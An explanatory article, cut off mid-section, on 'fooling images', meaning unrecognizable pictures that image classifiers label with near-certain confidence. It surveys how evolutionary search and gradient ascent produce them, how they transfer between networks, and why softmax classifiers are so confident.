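# Unrecognizable Images That Classifiers Label with Confidence, and Their Use in Security

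## What is a fooling image?

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognize as any object but that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into named categories, assigns to a category with near certainty. The best-known examples look like television static. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave such pictures to a widely used classifier, which labeled one a lion and another a motorcycle, with confidence above 99%. They had made the pictures with an automatic search that kept whatever raised the classifier's scores, and had hoped the results would be recognizable.

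A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognize but a classifier labels with high confidence. Static that gets a low score for every label does not qualify, nor does a drawing that both people and the classifier call a starfish. The picture must be unrecognizable to people who haven't been told the label, since Nguyen and colleagues observed that traces of the category sometimes become visible once a viewer knows it, such as red stitching on a white ground in a picture labeled "baseball". The confidence threshold is a convention. Nguyen and colleagues mostly reported cases above 99%, whereas Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, counted any meaningless input to which a classifier gave more than 50% for some label. Whether a picture qualifies also depends on the classifier, since another one may give the same pixels a different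 label or a much lower confidence.

Before the term "fooling image" existed, researchers used "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would put in none of the available categories. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the traditional remedy was to give the classifier an extra output for them. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the original fooling-image experiments on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, two designs newer than the classifiers of 2014, and could still make unrecognizable pictures that both labeled with high confidence.

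### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label in a list that its makers fixed in advance. The makers train it by running it on a large set of labeled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, often many millions of them, so that the correct label tends to get the highest score. The classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Unless the makers add a "none of these" label, the classifier gives every picture one of the listed labels, even when none fits. A chat model that describes pictures in free text is not a classifier in this sense.

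The last arithmetic step yields one raw score per label, and a raw score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula with the name softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%. For a list of n labels with raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the share of label i is

confidence in label i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Confidence, in this field, means the share that the formula gives to a label, usually the label with the largest share.

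A calculation shows how easily the share approaches 100%. Suppose the list has 1,000 labels and the raw score of one label exceeds each of the 999 others by the same lead, d. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the winner's exponential leaves

confidence = 1 / [1 + 999 × exp(−d)]

A lead of 5 gives only about 13%, because the shares of the other 999 labels together make up the rest. A lead of 10 gives about 96%, and a lead of about 16.1 gives 99.99%. With only 10 labels, a lead of about 11.4 is enough for 99.99%. A label of "99.99% lion" therefore doesn't require an enormous gap between raw scores. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes the frequency of very high confidences partly to this exponential, because small additions to the raw scores can change the shares substantially and an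 even spread over the labels is rare.

The formula also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Softmax compares the labels with each other and has no separate measure of whether any of them fits the picture. Adding the same amount to every raw score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A picture whose raw scores are all low therefore gets the same confidence as one whose raw scores are all high, if the gaps between the scores are the same.

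### MNIST and ImageNet

Most experiments on fooling images use classifiers trained on one of two public collections. One of these, MNIST, contains 70,000 grayscale images of digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and the labels are 0 to 9. The task is easy by present standards. LeNet, the MNIST classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used, mislabeled 0.94% of the test digits.

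ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with more than 14 million pictures by August 2014. Its influence comes mainly from an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organizers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had people label them, and gave each picture one correct label out of 1,000 categories, chosen so that none contains another. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers who call a classifier "trained on ImageNet" usually mean that it was trained on the 2012 edition of this competition set, which has about 1.3 million training pictures. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of AlexNet, a well-known network trained on that edition. Their version's first answer was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

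The 1,000 categories cover the world unevenly. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 118 of them are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. This affects confidence because a pattern that raises the raw score of one spaniel may also raise the scores of other spaniels, and softmax then divides probability among them. Every training picture also has a label from the list, so ordinary training includes no examples of pictures that show none of the listed things, or of how low the scores for such pictures should be.

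We can judge a fooling image's confidence by comparing it with the confidence that real photographs get. Nguyen and colleagues found that AlexNet's median confidence on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for photographs it labeled correctly and 33.7% for those it labeled incorrectly. An image of static that scores above 99% therefore gets a higher confidence than the typical photograph, even among those AlexNet labels correctly.

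A classifier's confidence may not match how often it is right. When a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, it should rain about nine times in ten, but *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) repeats the common criticism that a 90% softmax share carries no such guarantee. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an MNIST classifier that mislabeled 1.69% of test digits, with an average confidence of 86% in those wrong labels. Its average confidence on random noise was 91%. Correctly labeled images still tended to score higher than errors and unfamiliar inputs, so comparing confidence scores gives some information even when the scores are wrong as probabilities.

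Goodfellow and colleagues argue that when an input shows none of the listed things, a softmax classifier should spread its shares almost evenly, which with 1,000 labels means about 0.1% each. They also considered a design whose outputs don't have to total 100%. Each label has its own yes-or-no output, so all of them can be near zero at once. They gave 10,000 samples of random noise to MNIST classifiers of both designs. The softmax version assigned more than 50% to some digit for 98.35% of the samples, and the version with separate outputs did so for 68%. Forcing the outputs to total 100% therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

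### Perturbed images and adversarial patches

Fooling images are one kind of input constructed to make a classifier err. The most studied kind is the perturbed image, an ordinary photograph changed so slightly that people still see the original object, but the classifier labels it as something else. Perturbed images are usually called "adversarial examples", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted change to a real input. Some authors use the term more loosely to include fooling images.

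In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the first perturbed images of this kind. They took a photograph x that the classifier labeled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier give x + r that label while keeping all pixel values within the legal range. In one set of examples, AlexNet labeled every altered photograph "ostrich". A person comparing the original and altered versions side by side sees no difference. The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

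An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or pasted, that covers part of a scene and causes the classifier to report a chosen label for the whole. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although a person can still see the banana and notebook beside the sticker. They designed the sticker by pasting trial versions onto many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting the pattern to raise the "toaster" score across all of them. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted in the same way, worked far less well. The researchers suspect that the method exploits the rule of one label per picture, which rewards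 a network for finding the most conspicuous item and ignoring the rest.

People can correctly label a perturbed image or an image with a patch, but no label on the classifier's list is right for a fooling image, because it shows nothing that the list covers. Gupta and colleagues consider this failure more severe in some respects, since the classifier confidently assigns a category to a picture that never contained anything from it. That is a reasonable view of what the classifier has failed to learn, but it does not settle which kind of image is more dangerous in use, since a human inspector finds nothing odd about a perturbed image.

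The border between fooling images and perturbed images is not sharp. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, treats them as two ends of one curve. For a perturbed image, the change to a photograph must stay below a small limit and the label must switch. Borji reversed both requirements, so that the change had to exceed a large limit and the label had to stay the same. As the limit rose, small color photographs turned into colored noise, yet the classifier kept the original label at close to 100% confidence. These images are fooling images by the definition above if people cannot name them, but Borji's evidence for that is only a pilot with five participants and some indirect measures. The curve also covers only images that start from a photograph. The static images of Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels, so there was no original object whose label could be preserved.

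### Why CAPTCHA designers might take an interest

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, and that most people can pass but computer programs should fail. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk or stuffing online polls. Early versions showed distorted letters and depended on people reading them better than software could, an advantage that shrinks as software improves. A CAPTCHA could instead use a fooling image, in which a person sees no object but a classifier may report a lion. If a program relies on that classifier and selects the picture as a lion, it makes a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. A designer can build a test around this mistake, provided that the picture fools whatever classifier the unknown program uses and that people do not select it.

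## How are such images made, and how well does each method work?

To make a fooling image, someone chooses a label and repeatedly makes small changes to a picture to raise the classifier's confidence in that label, stopping when the confidence is high. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods, two of which were evolutionary searches. An evolutionary search makes random changes and keeps those that raise the confidence. It needs only the confidences that the classifier returns, so it also works on a classifier whose inner workings are secret. The two searches differed in how they described the image. One listed every pixel (direct encoding), and the other used a small network to compute each pixel's color from its position (CPPN encoding). The third method, gradient ascent, uses the classifier's internal numbers to calculate how each pixel should change, so it requires a copy of the classifier.

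The networks in these experiments are old. LeNet, the digit classifier, dates from 1998, and the ImageNet networks AlexNet and GoogLeNet date from 2012 and 2014.

### Evolutionary search with one champion per label

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of them (mutation), and retains whatever scores best on a chosen measure. Here the candidates are pictures and the measure is the classifier's confidence in a label. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm pursues one goal, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 separate searches. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, present as a general way to fill a map with the best solution found for each of its cells. For fooling images, the map has one cell per label, and the search runs as follows:

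1. Create a batch of random images and record the classifier's confidence in every label for each of them.
2. For every label, store the image with the highest confidence as that label's champion.
3. Pick one champion at random and copy it.
4. Mutate the copy.
5. Run the classifier on the mutated copy and record its confidence in every label.
6. Compare the copy with the champion of every label, and replace each champion that it beats. One copy may replace several champions, or none.
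7. Go back to step 3 until the planned number of generations is over.

A generation is a batch of such rounds. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiments, they used a population of 400, which they give as the original setting. Over 5,000 generations, the classifier runs two million times, or 2,000 times for each label.

Searching for all labels at once can also improve the results for each label. This kind of search often gets stuck on a candidate that every small change makes worse, even though much better candidates exist elsewhere. Mouret and Clune note that a good solution for one cell sometimes comes from mutating the best solution for a very different cell, and they cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. The choice does not seem to affect the fooling result, however. Nguyen and colleagues report, without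 showing the data, that evolving images for one label at a time led to the same findings but took more computation.

Shared ancestry makes some pictures from the same run look alike. In one run, the highest-scoring pictures for three kinds of lizard resembled each other, as did those for three small, fluffy dog breeds. A separate run produced different designs for the same lizards and dogs. Each label therefore has many unrelated pictures that score highly, and which ones a run finds depends on chance.

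### Direct encoding

In direct encoding, the search treats an image as a list of numbers. An MNIST image has 784 gray values, and an ImageNet image has 196,608 numbers (hue, saturation and brightness for each of 256 × 256 pixels). Every number starts at a random value between 0 and 255, so the first images are static. When the search mutates an image, each number has a 10% chance of changing, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because each number is set and changed independently of its neighbors, the results still look like static.

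On MNIST, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognizable images of all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this happened because the training set was small, and a network can memorize the peculiarities of a small set. They next tested AlexNet, which was trained on more than twenty times as many images.

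The method did much worse on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 labels and five runs was 21.59%, but the search found images for 45 labels that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The test was also a little stricter than on MNIST, because each image was scored by AlexNet's average confidence over ten crops, five of them mirrored. A pattern that worked only in one exact position therefore did little to raise the score.

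A low median might mean that AlexNet is hard to fool with static, or only that the search was too weak to find the right static. The mutation schedule makes the second explanation more likely. At the starting rate of 10%, a mutation alters about 19,700 of the image's 196,608 numbers, most likely far too many to improve a picture that is already good. After 15 halvings, at generation 15,000, a mutation alters an average of 0.6 numbers. If the search followed the published rule to the end, most of the copies it made in the last 5,000 generations were identical to their parents.

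The repeat experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports the same conclusion. At the original settings, which allow 8,000 classifier runs per label, they obtained a median confidence of 25.89% on AlexNet, close to the first result. With 50,000 runs per label and a population of 1,000, the median rose to 99.91%. The mean was lower, at 93.76%, because confidence stayed low for some labels. Given the longer search, AlexNet was about as easy to fool with static as LeNet.

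### CPPN encoding

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that draws a single picture. It takes the x and y coordinates of a pixel and outputs that pixel's color. Running it once for every pixel produces the whole image.

The regular look of these images comes from the functions that the nodes of the network apply to their inputs. Nguyen and colleagues allowed four: sine, Gaussian (a bell curve), sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and linear. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, explain that a single node is enough for a symmetry or a repetition. Suppose that x and y run from −1 to 1, with zero at the center of the picture. A node that computes the bell curve

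g(x) = exp(−x²)

gives the same value at x and at −x, for example about 0.78 at both 0.5 and −0.5. The left half of its pattern is therefore the mirror image of the right half. A node that computes

s(y) = sin(10πy)

returns to the same value whenever y increases by 0.2, which gives ten identical horizontal bands between the bottom and the top. A further node that receives only g(x) and s(y), and computes, say, the sigmoid of 2g(x) + s(y), has both properties. Its pattern repeats ten times vertically, and each repetition is symmetrical from left to right.

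Mutations change this small network rather than the pixels directly. They can change the strength of a connection, add a node or swap one function for another. The search starts with networks that have no intermediate nodes, which can draw only simple patterns, and adds nodes over time. Changing one number in the network can widen every stripe in the picture or shift all its colors together, whereas direct encoding would require coordinated changes to thousands of pixels.

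Nguyen and colleagues had reason to hope that the CPPN encoding would produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, and had produced pictures of recognizable things, such as a skull that Kumar and colleagues study. When Nguyen and colleagues ran an ImageNet classifier on a selection of Picbreeder images, the top label was often related to the name the human breeder had chosen. CPPN evolution could therefore produce pictures on which people and classifiers agree, at least when people did the selecting. In their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues selected images by the classifier's confidence instead.

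On MNIST, median confidence again reached 99.99% by generation 200. The images had more strokes and bars than static does, but still no legible digits. Across 50 runs, images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. Images for "3" and "8" often resembled each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8.

On ImageNet, the choice of encoding made a large difference. Indirect encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter of the number used for direct encoding, and many images reached 99.99%. The typical evolved image therefore scored about as high as the typical photograph that AlexNet labels correctly (86.7%).

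The 88.11% figure covers all the evolved images, including some that are not fooling images in the strict sense. Nguyen and colleagues note that some resemble the object named by their label, among them a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel and a strawberry. Many more show part of what the label describes, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. Deciding which images count as fooling images is a matter of judgment, and the paper reports no experiment that tested this with viewers. The images are varied and far from random, and a selection of them was accepted into a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming that took 35.5% of submissions.

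Confidence stayed low for the dog and cat labels. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. The network sees far more training pictures of these animals than of others, and may have learned them better. The search may also have had trouble finding a pattern that scores high for one breed but not for similar breeds. Under the second explanation, the low confidence would come from having many similar breeds among the labels, and would not show that the network had learned dogs better. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

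Many CPPN images repeat one motif, such as the buttons of a remote control. The repetition could come from the sine functions alone, or selection could favor it. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand and ran the classifier again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had added to it, but the remaining copies alone produced nearly the same confidence. A grid with far more buttons than any real remote control scored higher than a grid with fewer.

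Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune report in *Fooling Code*, the page that accompanies their software, that an MNIST run of 200 generations took about five minutes on a four-core computer and an ImageNet run of 5,000 generations took about four days on 128 cores. Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet run at the same settings took 2.8 hours on a current graphics processor.

### Gradient ascent

Evolutionary search discovers by trial which changes help. With a copy of the network, trial is unnecessary, because the same calculus that trains a classifier also gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the confidence would rise if that value grew slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. Gradient ascent moves the whole image a small step in that direction, recalculates, and steps again:

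xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε × ∂pᵢ/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, pᵢ is the confidence in the chosen label i, and ε sets the step size. Gradient ascent uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the network.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who had a different aim. They wanted to see what a network had learned about a category, and so looked for an image x that makes

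zᵢ(x) − λ‖x‖²

as large as possible, where zᵢ is the raw score of the label before softmax and the second term is a penalty on extreme pixel values. They avoided the softmax share on purpose, since an image can raise it merely by lowering the scores of the other labels. The derivative of the softmax formula makes their point visible:

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ × (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ × ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The first term in the parentheses raises the score of the chosen label. The sum subtracts the changes that would raise each label's score, weighted by that label's current share. If a rival label holds most of the share, much of the step goes into lowering the rival's score, which need not add anything that looks like the chosen object. Simonyan and colleagues also tried this version and found the pictures less clear. Their own pictures contained recognizable pieces such as dog faces and fox ears, but they did not report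 how confidently the classifier labeled them.

To find out how confident a network could become, Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to increase a label's softmax probability directly. They started from the average of all ImageNet training pictures, which is nearly featureless, and added random noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step out of 255. They continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images for the 20 labels they show are mostly unrecognizable, and look like neither the static produced by direct encoding nor the patterns produced by CPPNs. Different starting noise produces different final images.

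They then added restraints, and the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* lists the settings. The simplest is weight decay. After subtracting the average picture, they multiplied the image at every step by 1 − γ, with γ = 0.01. This has the same effect as the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, because the slope of λ‖x‖² is 2λx, so a step of size ε against it multiplies x by 1 − 2ελ. Unless the gradient keeps renewing a change to a pixel, the change shrinks to about 37% of its size within 100 steps. The images became more recognizable, and the average confidence fell only to 98.59%.

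A second set of images used a weaker decay (γ = 0.001), a slight blur after every step to remove fine grain, and a rule that set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. A third set used a little more blur and smaller steps. The blur and decay act at full strength whatever the step size, so with smaller steps they dominate the search. Many labels no longer reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer. The trade-off between recognizability and confidence is mild, since a picture with visible traces of the object can still score above 98%.

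Later methods constrain the images much more. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys methods that do not alter pixels directly. One of them trains a separate network to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into something like an ImageNet photograph, then uses gradient ascent to adjust the code until the classifier's score for a label is high. Applied to a version of AlexNet, this method produces pictures of candles and other objects that people can recognize, whereas unconstrained gradient ascent on the same network produces colored noise.

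In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) reached a similar result without a trained generator, using CLIP, a family of models that measure how well a picture matches a text. Ascent on individual pixels gave noise, as it had with AlexNet. They then represented the picture as a sum of layers from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, each enlarged to full size, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise. Changing the coarsest layer tints the whole picture, while changes to finer layers affect smaller areas. This method produced recognizable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption.

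The same network can therefore give high scores to both recognizable and unrecognizable images, and the search method largely determines which kind is found. A search finds unrecognizable images when nothing constrains it to the structure of photographs. CPPNs also impose relationships between pixels, but these produce symmetries and stripes that photographs seldom have.

Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that much searching was needed. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with ten labels. They started with an image of random noise, took a single gradient step toward a chosen label, and counted the attempt as a success if the network's confidence in that label was at least 50%. Averaged over the ten labels, 75.3% of attempts succeeded. Every attempt succeeded for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% did for airplanes, the hardest label. Goodfellow and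 colleagues called the evolutionary algorithms overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet, and attributed the elaborate structure of the CPPN images to the encoding. The exception is important because ImageNet has more labels, which makes a step toward one label more likely to raise the network's confidence in another by accident. A threshold of 50% is also far easier to reach than 99%.

### The same searches on newer networks

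Gupta and colleagues ran both evolutionary methods on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (2016) and ViT-B/16 (2020). AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

They also tried their own method, which is simpler than either. It starts from a black image, picks one pixel and one of its three color values at random, sets that value to a random number, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the chosen label rises. It uses no population and no exchange between labels. The table gives each method's median confidence over 1,000 labels.

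| Method | Classifier runs per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN encoding, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN encoding, longer search | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, longer search | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| One pixel at a time | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

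ViT-B/16, the newest of the three networks, was the easiest to fool with static. At the original settings, direct encoding brought it to a median of 95% and the other two to less than 30%. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with both evolutionary methods, but the one-pixel method took it to 98%. A network that looks resistant under one search may therefore be fooled by another, so a low figure applies only to that combination of network and search.

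The one-pixel method produces almost empty images. Those for AlexNet differ from plain black in a median of 2.35% of their pixels, roughly 1,200 out of 50,000, and those for ResNet-50 in 1.25%. The method is also fast, taking 12 minutes to cover all 1,000 labels for AlexNet and about 100 minutes for ViT-B/16, whereas the longer CPPN search took more than three days for each network. But on AlexNet its mean confidence was 75.42%, well below the median of 96.85%, so a sizable minority of labels scored poorly. The method did worst when it started from random static instead of a plain canvas.

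### Do the images fool other networks?

In all these experiments, the search had access to the network it was fooling. A CAPTCHA designer has no such access, so it matters whether an image made for one network also fools another, which researchers call transfer. Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer only with CPPN images.

The researchers' first test used two ImageNet networks with the same design and training data, which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. The researchers evolved 1,000 images on each network and ran the other network on them. On average, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. With 1,000 possible labels, chance would explain almost none of this agreement. But only 6.1% of the images received at least 99% confidence from both networks. Of the images on which the networks agreed, 96.6% received higher confidence from the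 network they were evolved on.

The two MNIST networks gave the same label to fewer images, 46.0%, even though there are only ten labels. But 27.3% of all images scored 99% or more on both networks. Images for the digits 9, 6 and 2 transferred best, and independent runs had converged on similar designs for these digits.

Transfer was much weaker between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended top label to 20.7% of the images made for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those made for AlexNet. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, which favors transfer, and these figures count matching labels at any confidence. The 6.1% from twin networks is more relevant to someone who needs an unknown classifier to be almost certain of a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues give no corresponding figure for networks of different designs.

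A search can produce images that fool several networks by scoring each image on all of them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, using the average of the three confidences as the score. After 4,000 generations, the images for 231 of the 1,000 labels had an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median across all labels was 65.2%. An average of 90% over three networks means that each gave at least 70%, so each of those 231 images fooled all three. However, CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet, so this is closer to a test of two designs than of three. The experiment shows that a search can find images that fool several networks when it has the scores of each, but nobody tested the 231 images on a fourth network.

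## Why is the classifier so confident?

Very different search methods all find meaningless pictures that classifiers label with more than 99% confidence, so such pictures can't be rare accidents. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's arithmetic and in its training, and some attribute the high confidence partly to the search itself.

### Many small effects

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one. It multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get each raw score. For a picture with n values x₁ to xₙ, the lead of one label over another is

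lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + a constant

where each w is the value's weight for the first label minus its weight for the second. Suppose someone raises every value with a positive w by a small amount ε and lowers every other value by ε. Each of the n terms then adds to the lead, and the total gain is

gain = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weight differences. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01, a figure chosen for illustration, a shift of 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1 gains a lead of 16.1, enough for 99.99% among 1,000 labels. The shift is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Applied to a plain gray picture on which all labels tie, it leaves a gray picture with a faint grain.

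This sum covers one rival label at a time. A single pattern can't exactly match the weight differences for all 999 rivals, as Goodfellow and colleagues note for classifiers with many labels. But a compromise pattern may need only a slightly larger shift. If the labels' weights are unrelated to each other and follow a bell curve, a shift of about 0.015 gains the same lead over every rival.

The direction of the shift matters far more than its size. If the signs are random, most of the gains and losses cancel, and a shift of 0.0107 typically changes the lead by only 0.04. Even random black and white static, the largest possible shift from mid-gray, would typically change it by only about 2. This example therefore requires a search to find the right signs. Fewer but larger changes can have the same effect, since shifting 1,610 values across the full range also gains 16.1. The nearly black images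 that Gupta and colleagues made by altering about 1,200 pixels fit this pattern.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. They changed a picture of a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts in one fixed direction and plotted a deep network's ten raw scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines over long stretches, and the predictions became extreme as the digit became unrecognizable.

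They also tested other kinds of classifier on the random noise that had fooled their deep softmax network almost every time, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear classifier gave some digit more than 50% for 59.8% of the samples, with an average confidence of 70.8% in these errors. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores come from bell curves centered on particular points, made no such errors. The problem is therefore not limited to deep networks, although it was worse in the deep network. The noise was also unusually extreme. Its values had a standard deviation of 1 around zero, so about two-thirds of them fell outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST pixels, and a linear classifier's score grows with distance from its decision boundary.

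Goodfellow and colleagues also use linearity to explain transfer, suggesting that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabeled a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Fooling images give this explanation weaker support, since AlexNet and GoogLeNet each gave the intended label to only about a fifth of the images made for the other. A shared linear part would explain some of the transfer, but most of these fooling images must depend on something particular to one network.

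*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the linear account the generally accepted explanation of perturbed images. However, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists the objection that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to them. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) rejects the idea that a large number of pixels is the cause, and argues that small changes can fool a classifier when the boundary between two labels runs close to the real pictures.

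A simple case supports this criticism. Replacing every pixel with four identical ones and making the weights a quarter as large leaves a classifier's scores unchanged. This quadruples the number of values n but doesn't change m × n, so the higher resolution doesn't make the classifier easier to fool. The example with 150,528 values therefore depends on the assumed weight of 0.01 as much as on the number of pixels. The criticism weakens the linear account of fooling images less, because a fooling image doesn't have to stay close to any photograph and can lie as far from the boundary as the pixel range allows.

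### Regions without limit

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) turned the idea that scores grow with distance into a theorem. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region it is exactly linear, so the raw score of label k is

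zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

where the dot stands for multiplying matching values and adding the products, and the weights vₖ and constant aₖ are fixed for that region.

The theorem assumes that no two labels have identical weights in the same region. Then for almost any input x, multiplying all its values by a large enough factor α brings the confidence in some label as close to 100% as desired. The proof has three steps:

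1. The inputs αx lie on a straight ray. The regions are convex, meaning that the line between any two points of a region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region never comes back. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region the score of label k is α × (vₖ · x) + aₖ, which is a straight line in α. The label with the steepest line eventually overtakes all the others. Two labels can tie for steepest only at exceptional inputs, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input.
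3. The winner's lead over every other label then grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a confidence that approaches 100%.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because the growth requires an unbounded space and a pixel value cannot exceed full brightness. They ran experiments to measure how much of the effect remains when pixel values stay within the valid range. The table gives their results for ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 labels).

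| Training set | Average confidence on blurred noise | After adjusting the noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Scaled noise above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

For the first two columns, Hein and colleagues blurred random static or shuffled photographs and stretched the result to the allowed range. They then used gradient steps to raise the confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. For the last two columns, they multiplied unblurred static by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum.

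The clipped pictures are valid images and nearly all of them fool the network, but they are unusual. Multiplying noise by 8.1 pushes about seven-eighths of its values past full brightness, so a typical clipped CIFAR-10 input is almost white with scattered specks. The adjusted noise is more informative about fooling images. On average, the networks were much less confident about unmodified noise, but a limited change in the right direction raised their confidence to 100%. This result fits the argument about many small effects better than the theorem, because the starting picture didn't have to change much.

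Strict piecewise linearity isn't necessary either. The theorem doesn't cover ViT-B/16, which uses curved activation functions and relates image patches in a way that is not linear in the pixels. But Gupta and colleagues found it the easiest of their three networks to fool with static.

Some classifiers do lose confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF network gives every label nearly the same confidence once an input is far enough from all the training examples, because every bell curve has fallen almost to zero there. But RBF networks generalize poorly. The shallow one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary test digits, and the deeper ones they tried to train had high error even on the training set. Linear components help a network apply what it learned from one example to others that differ from it,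 but they also extend its confidence to those inputs.

### A model that only compares labels

Nguyen and colleagues favor an explanation based on what the classifier models. A discriminative model estimates p(label | image), the probability of each label given the image. A generative model also estimates p(image), the probability of encountering such an image at all. The two are related by

p(label | image) = p(image and label) / p(image)

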